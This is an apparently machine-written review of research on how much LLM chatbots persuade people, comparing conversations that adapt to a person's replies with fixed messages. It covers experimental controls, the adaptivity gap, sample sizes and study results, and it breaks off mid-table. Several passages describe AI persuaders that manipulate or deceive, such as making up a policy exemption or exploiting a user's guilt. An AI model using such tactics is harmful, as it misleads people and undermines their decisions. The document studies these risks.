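# Evaluating AI persuasion that adapts to a person's replies

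## Persuasion in conversation and what fixed-message tests leave out

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a computer system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, changes what people believe or do. Political scientists and psychologists do this research. AI developers do it too, because the same ability that could help a clinic persuade patients to adopt healthier habits could also serve a disinformation campaign. Many early tests gave each person a single written argument to read, but in a conversation the system can adapt each message to the person's replies.

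In an invented example, a chatbot is instructed to win support for a charge on driving into a city centre. It opens with the city government's figures on air pollution. The man it is talking to replies that he doesn't trust official figures and is mainly worried about his mother, who can't manage the bus to her hospital appointments. The chatbot then drops the pollution figures, explains that the scheme exempts hospital patients, and asks how often she goes.

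The chatbot here is the persuader, and the man is the target, the person whose belief or behaviour the persuader is trying to change. A turn is one message from the target plus the persuader's reply, which is how Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) count turns in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, instead count each side's messages separately, and report a median of four turns for the participant and five for the chatbot.

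The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. A heater on a timer runs open-loop, but one controlled by a thermostat runs closed-loop because it responds to the room's temperature. Open-loop persuasion uses messages fixed in advance, while in closed-loop persuasion each message may depend on everything the target has said so far.

Persuasion is closed-loop if it depends on the person's replies, whether or not the text is written live. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 write a new "generic" message for each participant. The wording varied, but the persuasion was open-loop because the messages used no information about the participant. In *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, Brand and Stafford (2022) used a chatbot with a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants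 chose what to ask next, which makes this a limited form of closed loop. A control group saw the same questions and answers in random order. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes a borderline case, in which people wrote a mock social media post giving their view and reasons, and a language model replied with a single counterargument, which ended the exchange.

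### Personalisation, reaction and length

A conversation with a chatbot usually differs from a leaflet in several ways at once. The chatbot may have facts about the target from the start, it responds to replies, and it says much more. If the man in the example ends up in favour of the charge, any of these differences could be the reason.

Personalisation means tailoring to facts known before the conversation begins. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this by giving some models the person's starting attitude and written reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and similar data. On average this added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point. Other researchers have found larger gains from matching messages to personality or values, and *Sensed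 but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as divided. These results don't settle whether reacting to replies matters. In the 2025 conversations, the model could read and answer what people wrote whether or not it had their data, so the small gain from personalisation doesn't show that adapting to replies adds little.

Personalised messages can be hard to distinguish from reactions. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand built DebunkBot, a chatbot meant to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Its instructions included each person's belief score, and the first user message was an explanation the person had written for a survey before the conversation began. The model answered that explanation as though it were a reply. On the definitions above, DebunkBot's opening message was personalised, and only its later messages were reactions.

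A conversation may persuade more than a short fixed message because it contains more text, and this explanation is often the hardest to rule out. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues included a fixed message of 200 words for comparison, while its persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the 2026 study the AI wrote 294 words per reply, which adds up to more than 1,700 words over six turns.

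Argyle and colleagues tested a generic message, a "microtargeted" message written using the participant's background and views, and a six-turn conversation in which the model also had that background. Comparing the two messages isolates the effect of personalisation. Comparing the microtargeted message with the conversation holds personalisation roughly constant, but does not separate the effect of reacting to replies from the effect of length. Separating those requires a persuader that sees the person's replies (closed-loop) and one that does not (open-loop), both sending the same number of messages at the same length. The gain from adaptation is the difference between the best persuader of each kind.

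### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish persuasion from two other forms of influence, coercion and exploitation. Coercion uses threats or inducements that a person cannot resist, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative persuasion exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

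The chatbot's second message could fall under any of these headings. If the exemption for patients exists, it is a good reason that bears on the man's worry. If the chatbot made the exemption up, the message is deceptive. If the chatbot had instead exploited his guilt about his mother until he agreed to anything, that would be manipulation without a false statement. All of these are closed-loop, and all might move his opinion by the same amount, so we can't tell from the change in opinion how the chatbot produced it. For this reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their measure of changed beliefs "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

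The 2024 definition depends on whether an output is likely to convince someone and likely to degrade their decision-making, so nobody has to establish that a language model intended either. The 2026 paper, which has two of the same authors, describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which makes intent something to establish again. Real conversations mix rational and manipulative persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and also shames the client's body.

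The paper gives three reasons why generative AI changes the risk. A system can adjust its strategy to the user's input in real time, it can move someone over a prolonged exchange in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for people to review. Of the first two, only real-time adjustment requires a closed loop, in which the system responds to the person's replies. An open-loop persuader, which ignores replies, could also move someone in small steps, given enough time. The paper's category of "personalisation" partly blurs this distinction, since it covers adapting both to a psychological profile and to the mood a user shows in the dialogue.

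### The standard experiment

Most of the relevant studies use the same design as the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants first rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to a conversation with a persuader or to an active control, a similar conversation about something unrelated (in these experiments, a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political topic). Everyone then rates the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

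Suppose 400 people rate the driving charge and average 40. Half of them talk to the persuader, and the other half chat with a bot about holidays. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the second 43:

persuasive effect = 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points

The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but the control group also rose by 3, though nobody tried to persuade it. Perhaps people reconsidered when asked a second time, or felt more favorable toward everything after a pleasant chat. The researchers can subtract those 3 points because random assignment means the groups differ, on average, only in whom they talked to.

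Random assignment rarely produces two identical groups, and the first rating helps correct for the difference. Suppose the persuaded group started at 41 and the control group at 40. If people who start one point higher tend to finish 0.8 points higher, the starting difference accounts for 0.8 points of the final 9-point gap, and the adjusted effect is 8.2 points.

A nine-point change on this scale is an average, so it does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or 15 people in a hundred might have moved by 60 while the rest stayed put. Some studies do measure the share of people who support a policy. Chen and colleagues, for example, recoded answers as support or no support, so the rise of about 13 percentage points they report for a tuition policy means about 13 more supporters per hundred people.

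The choice of control also changes what the measured effect means. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, so their estimate includes any effect of chatting itself. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards slanted towards one side. Their estimate is the effect a conversation adds to that of the cards, which is likely to be smaller than an effect measured against small talk.

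Finally, a test has to ask people to rate the belief itself. Asking how persuasive a message seems is quicker, but Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such judgements. They cite earlier research on political messages, which found that perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks actual changes of mind.

### Why early tests used single messages

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled the experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Seven of its twelve estimates came from one-shot messages and five from interactive exchanges. Every test of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used a single message of under 200 words, and the interactive tests began with GPT-4, so the test format varied with the age of the model.

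Anthropic's *measuring model persuasiveness*, published in April 2024, is the best-known single-message persuasion test by an AI developer. It used 56 claims on 28 topics about which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Human writers and several Claude models each wrote arguments of about 250 words for the claims. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, were about as persuasive as the human ones.

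As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that their views barely changed. This is a weaker check than an active control, because a participant who feels obliged to look open-minded about space ethics may still refuse to say that water freezes at a different temperature. The desire to please the experimenter could therefore affect the main results without showing up in the control.

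Fixed-message tests are attractive because everyone assigned to an argument reads the same words, so a difference in effect comes from those words. An argument also costs almost nothing to produce, and another laboratory can show the same text to new people years later. Anthropic released all of its arguments and ratings for this kind of reuse.

Researchers lose most of the control that a fixed message allows when they test persuasion in conversation. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that DebunkBot wrote 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, with each participant's replies changing what it wrote next. They argue that a randomised trial therefore cannot control "the intervention itself". This slightly overstates the problem, because random assignment still gives a sound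 estimate of the average effect of talking to a given model under given instructions, even if no two transcripts match. Their objection does apply to explaining and repeating the result, since the average does not show which part of the conversation caused the effect, and a later team may find that the model has changed.

### What a single message leaves out

Anthropic acknowledged the main gap in its own test, which included no back-and-forth, questioning or answers to counterarguments. A fixed argument can address only the objections its author foresaw. For example, one DebunkBot participant objected to treating official government sources as proof of transparency. An author who expected this objection could add a paragraph about sources, but every reader would then get it, including those who had never doubted the sources.

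A fixed message also gives the persuader no way to find out why someone holds a view. One of the four treatments Argyle and colleagues tested was a "motivational interview", in which the model offered no arguments of its own and instead drew out the participant's experiences and competing beliefs. It was often the weakest of the four, so needing a conversation does not by itself make a tactic strong.

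Fixed-message tests also leave out changes of tactic. Chen and colleagues instructed the chatbot to adapt its approach to the participant's responses. A single-message score measures how well one approach works on average, but not whether a persuader could notice it failing and switch to another. Ratings taken only before and after a conversation do not show whether the switch worked either, so the experiment in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) asked people for their level of support after every message they received. The resulting series of ratings is called a belief trajectory.

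Single-message tests also give every participant the same amount of argument, such as 250 words. In a conversation, that amount can vary. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants paid a flat fee had to complete only two turns but stayed for seven on average. One DebunkBot participant, by contrast, told the chatbot to "take a hike". How much argument people hear therefore depends partly on the persuader. If two chatbots are equally convincing per message, the one people enjoy talking to will get more of its case across.

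## How to isolate the effect of reacting to replies

To isolate the effect of reacting to replies, a researcher needs an exact definition of that effect and a comparison group that differs only in that the AI doesn't react to replies. The definition is the easier part, because computer scientists have studied the same problem, called the "adaptivity gap", since 2004.

### The persuader as a rule

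When the chatbot in the driving-charge example opens the conversation, it has no information about how strongly the man is opposed or why. His replies are noisy evidence of both. If he says he distrusts official figures, that might be his real objection or only the first one that came to mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* models human targets in this way, with a hidden belief that changes from turn to turn.

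A persuader is then a rule that takes the conversation so far and returns the next message. With m for the persuader's messages, r for the target's replies and π for the rule:

mₜ₊₁ = π(m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, …, mₜ, rₜ)

In open-loop persuasion, the r's make no difference to the result. Let V(π) be the persuasive effect of a rule, averaged over the people it will meet. For a set number of messages of a set length,

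gain from adaptation = highest V(π) of any rule − highest V(π) of any rule that ignores replies

This number cannot be negative, because the best closed-loop persuader can always ignore the replies and use the best fixed sequence. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, likewise treat non-adaptive policies as a special case of adaptive ones.

Reacting to replies can make a real chatbot less persuasive than a good leaflet. It might mistake a joke for an objection, or drop a strong argument because of a single grumble. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model could find out what it needed from a conversation and then use it. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Revealing two particular facts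 would persuade the target, but revealing everything would lead it to choose a different proposal. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded in 65% of games when it could see what the target knew and valued, but in only 6%, no better than chance, when it had to ask. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. When they had to ask, humans asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game against 4.7) and revealed fewer than half as many facts. So o3 could use information about the target but was bad at getting it. Newer models may be better at this. The target was also a program that volunteers nothing, which makes it harder to read than most people.

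When Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people playing the same role, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without seeing the target's values, and seeing them did not significantly improve its success rate. The people may have volunteered more information than the program did, or o3's rhetoric may have worked on them regardless of their values. A chatbot can therefore do well in conversation without making much use of the replies.

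An experiment can only measure the difference between one particular chatbot and one particular fixed sequence, and neither is likely to be the best of its kind. A weak fixed sequence makes adaptation look more valuable than it is, and a chatbot that misreads people makes it look less valuable.

### An example with six objections

Suppose a target has one of six equally likely objections to the driving charge, and the persuader has a matching argument for each. The matching argument raises support by 10 points, and any other raises it by 1. The persuader learns the objection from the target's reply to the first argument.

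With two messages, a fixed plan uses two different arguments. One time in three, one of them matches and the total is 11 points. Otherwise it is 2:

1/3 × 11 + 2/3 × 2 = 5 points

An adaptive persuader's first argument usually doesn't match and earns 1 point, and its second earns 10. If the first argument happens to match, it earns 10 and the second earns 1, so the total is always 11.

| Messages | Fixed plan | Adaptive persuader | Gain from adaptation |
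|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

A test of adaptation has to fix the number of messages and report it, because extra messages can make up for not adapting. In this example, adapting doesn't help with one message, because there is no reply to react to, or with six, because the fixed plan has by then gone through every argument. The same persuader and the same people would show a gain of 6 points or none, depending on the number of messages. Comparing conditions with different numbers of messages is misleading. A six-message chat beats a two-message leaflet by 10 points here, but none of that difference comes from adaptation, since six fixed messages would have done as well.

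A fixed plan needs more messages to match an adaptive one when people's objections are more varied. With 60 equally likely objections, two fixed arguments yield 2.3 points on average, while the adaptive pair still yields 11. The fixed plan doesn't match the adaptive one until each persuader has sent 60 messages. Objections to a real policy probably cluster, with a few common ones and many rare ones, so a fixed plan would address most people's objections fairly soon and some people's almost never.

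Small changes to the assumptions change the results considerably. If only half of the targets reveal their objection and the rest write something uninformative, the adaptive persuader's two-message average falls to 8 points and its gain over the fixed plan falls to 3. If the persuader defends its first argument again whatever the reply, and repetition moves nobody, it averages 2.5 points, 2.5 fewer than the fixed plan. If a wrong argument annoys people and loses 2 points instead of gaining 1, a fixed plan averages zero however many messages it contains, because the expected harm cancels the expected benefit. An adaptive persuader that stops arguing once it has found the match still averages 8.3 points with two messages.

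### What optimisation theory adds

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák introduced the adaptivity gap for a packing problem in which an item's size is unknown until it is packed. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, describe the gap as the worst-case ratio between the value of the best adaptive policy and that of the best non-adaptive one. The gain from adaptation is the difference between these two values, which suits a scale in percentage points better than the ratio does. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) defines the gap for policies of the same "height", meaning the same number of choices. A persuasion test should similarly fix the number of messages.

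For one broad class of problems, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that the ratio never exceeds e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so a fixed plan can always get at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy gets. This bound need not hold for persuasion, and the ratio in the two-message example is 2.2. The proof assumes that the outcome of one choice carries no information about the others, but in the example, a reply to one argument raises the expected value of another from 2.5 points to 10. The proof also assumes that additional items never do harm. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the ratio has no upper limit without this second assumption, which the case of the annoying arguments violates.

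The gap can be much larger when the aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) gives examples where the ratio grows almost in proportion to the number of options. In the persuasion example, a fixed plan needs six messages to be sure of including the right argument, or 60 if there are 60 objections, while the adaptive persuader needs two in either case. Adaptation may therefore affect how fast people change their minds more than where they end up, and a study that takes only one rating after a long conversation would miss this.

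A persuader may not need many replies. Barak and Talgam-Cohen calculated the value of checking once how full the bag is, in a version of the packing problem where overfilling it forfeits everything. One check can raise the expected value by up to 69%, while for some sets of items unlimited checks can at least double it. In the six-objection example, a single reply provides the entire gain. A chatbot that reads one paragraph about someone's reasons and then writes a long answer may already get most of the possible benefit of reading what people write.

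### When the target knows what the persuader is doing

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies Bayesian persuasion, an economic model by Kamenica and Gentzkow, to chatbots. In this model, a sender commits in advance to a policy for what evidence to reveal in which circumstances. The receiver knows the policy and draws the correct statistical conclusion from whatever the sender reveals. The sender influences the receiver's choice by selecting what to reveal.

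*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of model to study whether a sender gains by first asking about the receiver's preferences. If the receiver has only two options and both sides' payoffs are linear in the unknown fact, the sender gains nothing. The receiver gives whichever answer will bring the most useful information, and the sender could achieve the same result with one well-designed disclosure for everybody. This equivalence fails when the receiver has more than two options or the payoffs are nonlinear. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) shows that in a more general setting, asking can raise the sender's expected payoff. Asking also makes the sender's best strategy practical to compute, whereas without it even a rough approximation can be impractical.

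Some of these games unfold over time without being closed-loop. In a model by Ely that Cheng and You describe, the relevant fact may change at any moment. The sender holds back news until the receiver is about to act differently, then releases it at random. The sender doesn't need to hear from the receiver, because a perfectly rational receiver's belief follows from the messages already sent. Cheng and You's own measure for language models is how much each message reveals about the facts, given the conversation so far. They interpret high values as adaptive signalling, but a fixed script that revealed a new fact in each message would also score highly.

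For experiments with people, the useful part of this theory is its prediction of when adaptation gives no advantage. The gain from adaptation depends on targets revealing their real objections without much thought about how the persuader will use them. Most people talking to a chatbot probably do this, but people who know it is studying their replies may be more guarded, so researchers should tell every group the same thing about the persuader.

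### Four ways a conversation can beat a message

A conversation may persuade more because it contains more information, or because the information is better chosen for the person. It may also hold attention, since someone who has to type an answer is less likely to skim. Finally, being answered has a social effect, and people may become more receptive to a partner who seems to have listened. *I see you, you see me*, a review of research on social presence, describes experiments in which everyone saw identical material but behaved differently depending on whether they believed it was live.

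Of these four channels, only better-chosen information and the persuasive effect of being answered depend on what the target writes. The formal definition counts both as gain from adaptation. A researcher worried about manipulation may still want to separate them, because finding an argument that addresses a person's doubt differs from making that person feel heard.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why DebunkBot works by removing possible causes one at a time. They instructed the AI to avoid facts in one version, roughly halved the length of its replies in another, and replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message in a third. If removing a feature shrinks the effect, that feature mattered; otherwise, it was not necessary.

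But an ingredient can have a large effect even if removing it changes nothing, because another ingredient may make up for its absence. In the six-objection example, the adaptive and fixed persuaders both earn 15 points with six messages. With only two messages, the adaptive persuader earns 11 and the fixed one earns 5. Removing one ingredient at a time would suggest that adaptation is worthless and length moderately useful, even though removing both loses 10 points. To detect this, researchers have to test short and long versions of both persuaders.

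Comparing separate studies doesn't isolate the effect of reacting to replies. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between one-shot and interactive formats, but they measured how persuasive language models were relative to humans, so their comparison would miss a format that helped both equally. The studies also differed in many ways besides format.

### Which control group removes which channel

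A control group removes a channel from the comparison if its members get as much of it as the people in the conversation.

| Control group | More information | Better-chosen information | Attention | Being answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Static text with the same claims | Removed | Depends on whose claims | Remains | Remains |
| Scripted sequence | Removed if lengths match | Remains | Mostly removed | Remains |
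| Yoked replay | Removed | Remains | Mostly removed | Remains |

Comparing a chatbot with a short message can show whether a campaign should replace its leaflets with a chatbot, but any of the four channels could explain the result.

Comparing an adaptive chatbot with a static text that makes the same claims removes the chatbot's advantage of saying more. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game around the same five arguments, each with a supporting fact. Software tracked which facts had come up and kept the "end session" button inactive until the chatbot had delivered all five. The study was well designed, though it had only 43 participants. Its design also removes nearly all of the benefit of choosing arguments well, because everyone gets every argument, as in the six-message row of the earlier table. The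 chatbot could adapt only the order, the wording and its answers to questions.

Researchers could instead let the chatbot choose its claims freely and write the static text afterwards from the transcripts. If readers get the claims the chatbot chose for someone with the same objection, the static text also benefits from that choice, so the comparison no longer measures the benefit of choosing claims to suit the person. The comparison still measures it if readers get claims chosen for someone not matched to them.

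A control group can use the same chat window but receive a scripted sequence of messages. People read a message, type a reply and receive the next message regardless of what they typed. Brand and Stafford used a related design, in which the control group saw the vaccine chatbot's questions and answers in random order. A language model can also write the messages during the chat, as long as it never sees the replies.

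Withholding an input from a live model can have side effects, however. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that received their heart rate and pupil size at every turn in some conversations and not in others. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not tell the difference. Conversations with the signals had 0.77 fewer turns on average, and 68% of the chatbot's replies in them contained a question, compared with 92% in the other conversations. The instructions also differed, because only the version with the signals told the model to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The conversations with the signals were more persuasive, but this could be due to the signals, the instructions or the chatbot's more assertive style. Enforcing the same number and length of messages is safer than hoping they stay equal.

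A yoked control isolates the effect of reacting to replies by giving each person the exact messages that the chatbot wrote for somebody else in the conversation group. The method is older than language models. In *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”*, an experimenter made a small robot respond to what toddlers did, recorded its movements and replayed them to other toddlers. Both groups saw the same movements, but the robot responded only to the children in the first group.

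In a chat, a yoked control matches the claims, tone, writing quality and length of the chatbot's messages, whereas a script may just be duller. In the two-message example, a yoked target receives two different arguments that the persuader chose for a stranger. The target has a one-in-three chance of getting the right one and moves by 5 points on average. The best fixed plan achieves the same average, so the comparison gives the correct gain of 6 points, as long as replaying the messages does not itself make them less persuasive.

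### The problem of ignored replies

The replay will often make the chatbot less persuasive. Suppose a baker says she opposes the driving charge because she delivers bread by van, and the chatbot answers that hospital patients are exempt and asks how often her mother goes. She will probably conclude that it is broken and stop taking it seriously. If her irritation is typical and lowers the yoked group's average from 5 points to 3, the apparent gain from adaptation rises from 6 points to 8, but the extra 2 points come from the chatbot seeming broken.

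Scripted sequences have the same flaw in a milder form, because each message may at least make sense on its own. In both cases, the flaw makes adaptation look better than it is. A replay also repeats the detours of someone else's conversation, whereas a planned script would address the most common objections first. People who feel ignored may also quit early. If researchers analyse only those who finished, they are comparing unusually patient people in the non-adaptive group with ordinary people in the adaptive one, so they should try to collect a final rating from everyone they assigned.

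One remedy is to write messages that don't presuppose any particular answer. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a rule-based chatbot that asked people what stopped them from flossing and how they might overcome it. The researchers wrote its questions so that none depended on another. This works for a scripted chatbot, but a yoked replay would need editing to remove phrases such as "your mother", so its messages would differ slightly from those the conversation group received.

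Preparing people for the format also helps. *Towards the automatic detection of social biomarkers in autism spectrum disorder* describes a conversation about food with an actress who appears only on video. She begins with a short warm-up, names the topics in advance and gives participants time to think about their answers, so that her fixed lines come when participants expect them. A persuasion study could tell participants that the chatbot will raise four points in turn. The conversation group would need to be told the same thing, or the two groups would also differ in their expectations.

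A more ambitious option is a chatbot that acknowledges each reply in a sentence and then gives the next argument on a fixed list. The baker would read that deliveries are a fair concern, followed by the scheduled paragraph on air pollution, so her reply would change only the acknowledgement. If this version persuades as well as the fully adaptive one, choosing arguments to fit the replies adds little, and most of the gain comes from having replies acknowledged. Researchers have to count the acknowledgement towards the message's length limit and keep the model from adding its own arguments to it.

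Researchers can also estimate the harm by adding a group that reads the scripted messages as a single document, with nowhere to reply, so nobody in it feels ignored. If the document persuades more than the scripted chat, the chat format is making the script less persuasive, and the document is the fairer benchmark for the adaptive persuader. If it persuades less, typing replies probably helps even when the persuader doesn't react to them. Randomising the persuader's tactic at each turn also avoids the problem, but it shows which message works best after which reply, not the total gain over a fixed plan.

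### How many people a test needs

Most of these comparisons involve small differences, because people in both groups have met a competent persuader. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to be able to detect and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final ratings that remains after allowing for people's first ratings. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists (80% "power"). With a residual standard deviation of 15 points and a difference of 1.5 points:

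n = 2 × 7.85 × 15² ÷ 1.5² ≈ 1,570 people per group

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting the 9-point effect of the whole conversation in the earlier driving-charge calculation would take about 44 people per group. In the six-objection example, detecting the 6-point gain at two messages would take about 100 people per group, and detecting the 1.5-point gain at five messages would take 1,570. A study with longer conversations may therefore need many more participants, even though each one supplies more text.

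Adjusting for first ratings greatly reduces the number of people needed. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 with first ratings, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to 15. Without it, the same test would need about 4,360 people per group. Crossing conversation length with adaptation requires more people. To detect that the gain from adaptation is 1.5 points smaller in long conversations than in short ones, researchers would need about 3,140 people in each of four groups. In a yoked design, they should also replay each transcript to only one person, because people who read the same transcript tend to react alike, so each additional reader adds less information.

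Costello and colleagues calculated that 150 people in each modified version and 350 in the original would give 80% power to detect a halving of the debunking effect. By the same formula, detecting a reduction of a tenth would require 25 times as many people. An experiment of the smaller size could therefore miss a modest contribution from dialogue.

Even with 1,570 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about one percentage point either side of the estimate, so a study that found no difference at all could not rule out a gain of one point. That is more than twice the average benefit of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025.

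## Experiments comparing conversations with fixed messages

At least seven experiments have compared a live conversation with a language model to fixed text. Conversation clearly did better in the largest experiment. In most of the others it did about as well as the text, and in one trial with parents a government leaflet did at least as well as two chatbots. The experiments differ widely in how much text each group received, which may explain much of the variation in their results.

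### Conversation against a 200-word message

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies.

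Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation with the model. GPT-4o's message had a persuasive effect of 6.1 percentage points, and conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive. The paper reports this gain as 41%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. GPT-4.5's message had an effect of 6.9 points, and conversation was 3.60 points, or 52%, more persuasive. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

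Differences this large in such a large sample are very unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of model can't explain them either, because the same model wrote the message and conducted the conversation. For GPT-4.5, the researchers excluded conversations with a version they had optimised for persuasion, because the ordinary version had written the messages.

Length is a much better candidate. The conversations averaged nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about one. People in the conversations probably also heard more facts. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found, comparing the eight strategies, that each extra claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The average conversation across all models contained 5.6 claims. If the 200-word message had contained none at all, the extra claims would be worth

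5.6 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7 points

That is a little over half of GPT-4o's 2.94-point advantage. But claim counts varied widely. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised information, which would add 7.5 points at the same rate. Extra claims could therefore account for a modest part of the advantage or all of it. The rate is only a rough guide, because strategies that produce more claims also differ in other ways.

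One of the eight strategies, deep canvassing, was to draw out the person's views before making any arguments. It did significantly worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction. A model that uses its early turns to ask questions has fewer left for arguing, and what it learned may not have made up for that. It may also have asked poor questions or made little use of the answers.

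### Six turns that did no better than one message

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 people on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position. Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their background, or had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 in the form of an argument or a motivational interview. One control group read about board games and another chatted about them.

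The researchers predicted that the generic message would be weakest and the motivational interview strongest. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the six-turn argument all had similar effects, of about 2.5 to 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The six-turn argument did no better than the generic message, even though the model also had the person's background data.

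Argyle and colleagues did not fix the arguments in advance. They asked GPT-4o to summarise in one sentence the core argument each participant had received, and found that the summaries had similar content in every treatment. The conversations therefore probably did not fail because their arguments were different and weaker. But a one-sentence summary does not show how many supporting points the model made, so the amount of information could still have differed.

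The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the British experiments, conversation increased the effect of a message by about half. At that rate, if a generic message in the American experiments had an effect of 3 points, a conversation would have an effect of 4.5. Argyle and colleagues estimate that their experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they might have missed an increase of this size, though they would very probably have detected an advantage of 3 points.

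The designs also differed in ways that could have favoured the fixed message in the American experiments. For the fixed messages, GPT-4 played an expert in persuasive writing and drafted the text in a series of steps. In the six-turn conversations, it was instructed to mimic how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. These conversations ended after six turns even if the person wanted to continue, whereas the British participants could go on to ten. Many Americans also have firm views on immigration and schools, which may leave less room for a good conversation to make a difference than the 707 British issues did.

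Hackenburg and colleagues say their results "conclusively demonstrate" the advantage of conversation, and contrast them with results from smaller studies. The evidence is conclusive that a conversation of several minutes persuades more than a 200-word message, but a longer message might have been as persuasive.

Conversation had one distinctive effect in the American experiments. On the subject of schools, only the two chat treatments made people significantly more willing to respect their opponents and see them as reasonable. Argyle and colleagues suggest this happened because the model argued for tolerance in many of these chats. If so, the effect may have come from the content of the chats rather than the experience of being answered.

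### Longer fixed texts

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison with fixed text. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and some other cancers, or who weren't sure whether they had. One group received nothing, another spent at least three minutes reading material from their own country's health authorities, and two others talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The model was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three sentences per message for the other.

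| Group | Words received | Effect on intention to vaccinate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 589 to 680 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
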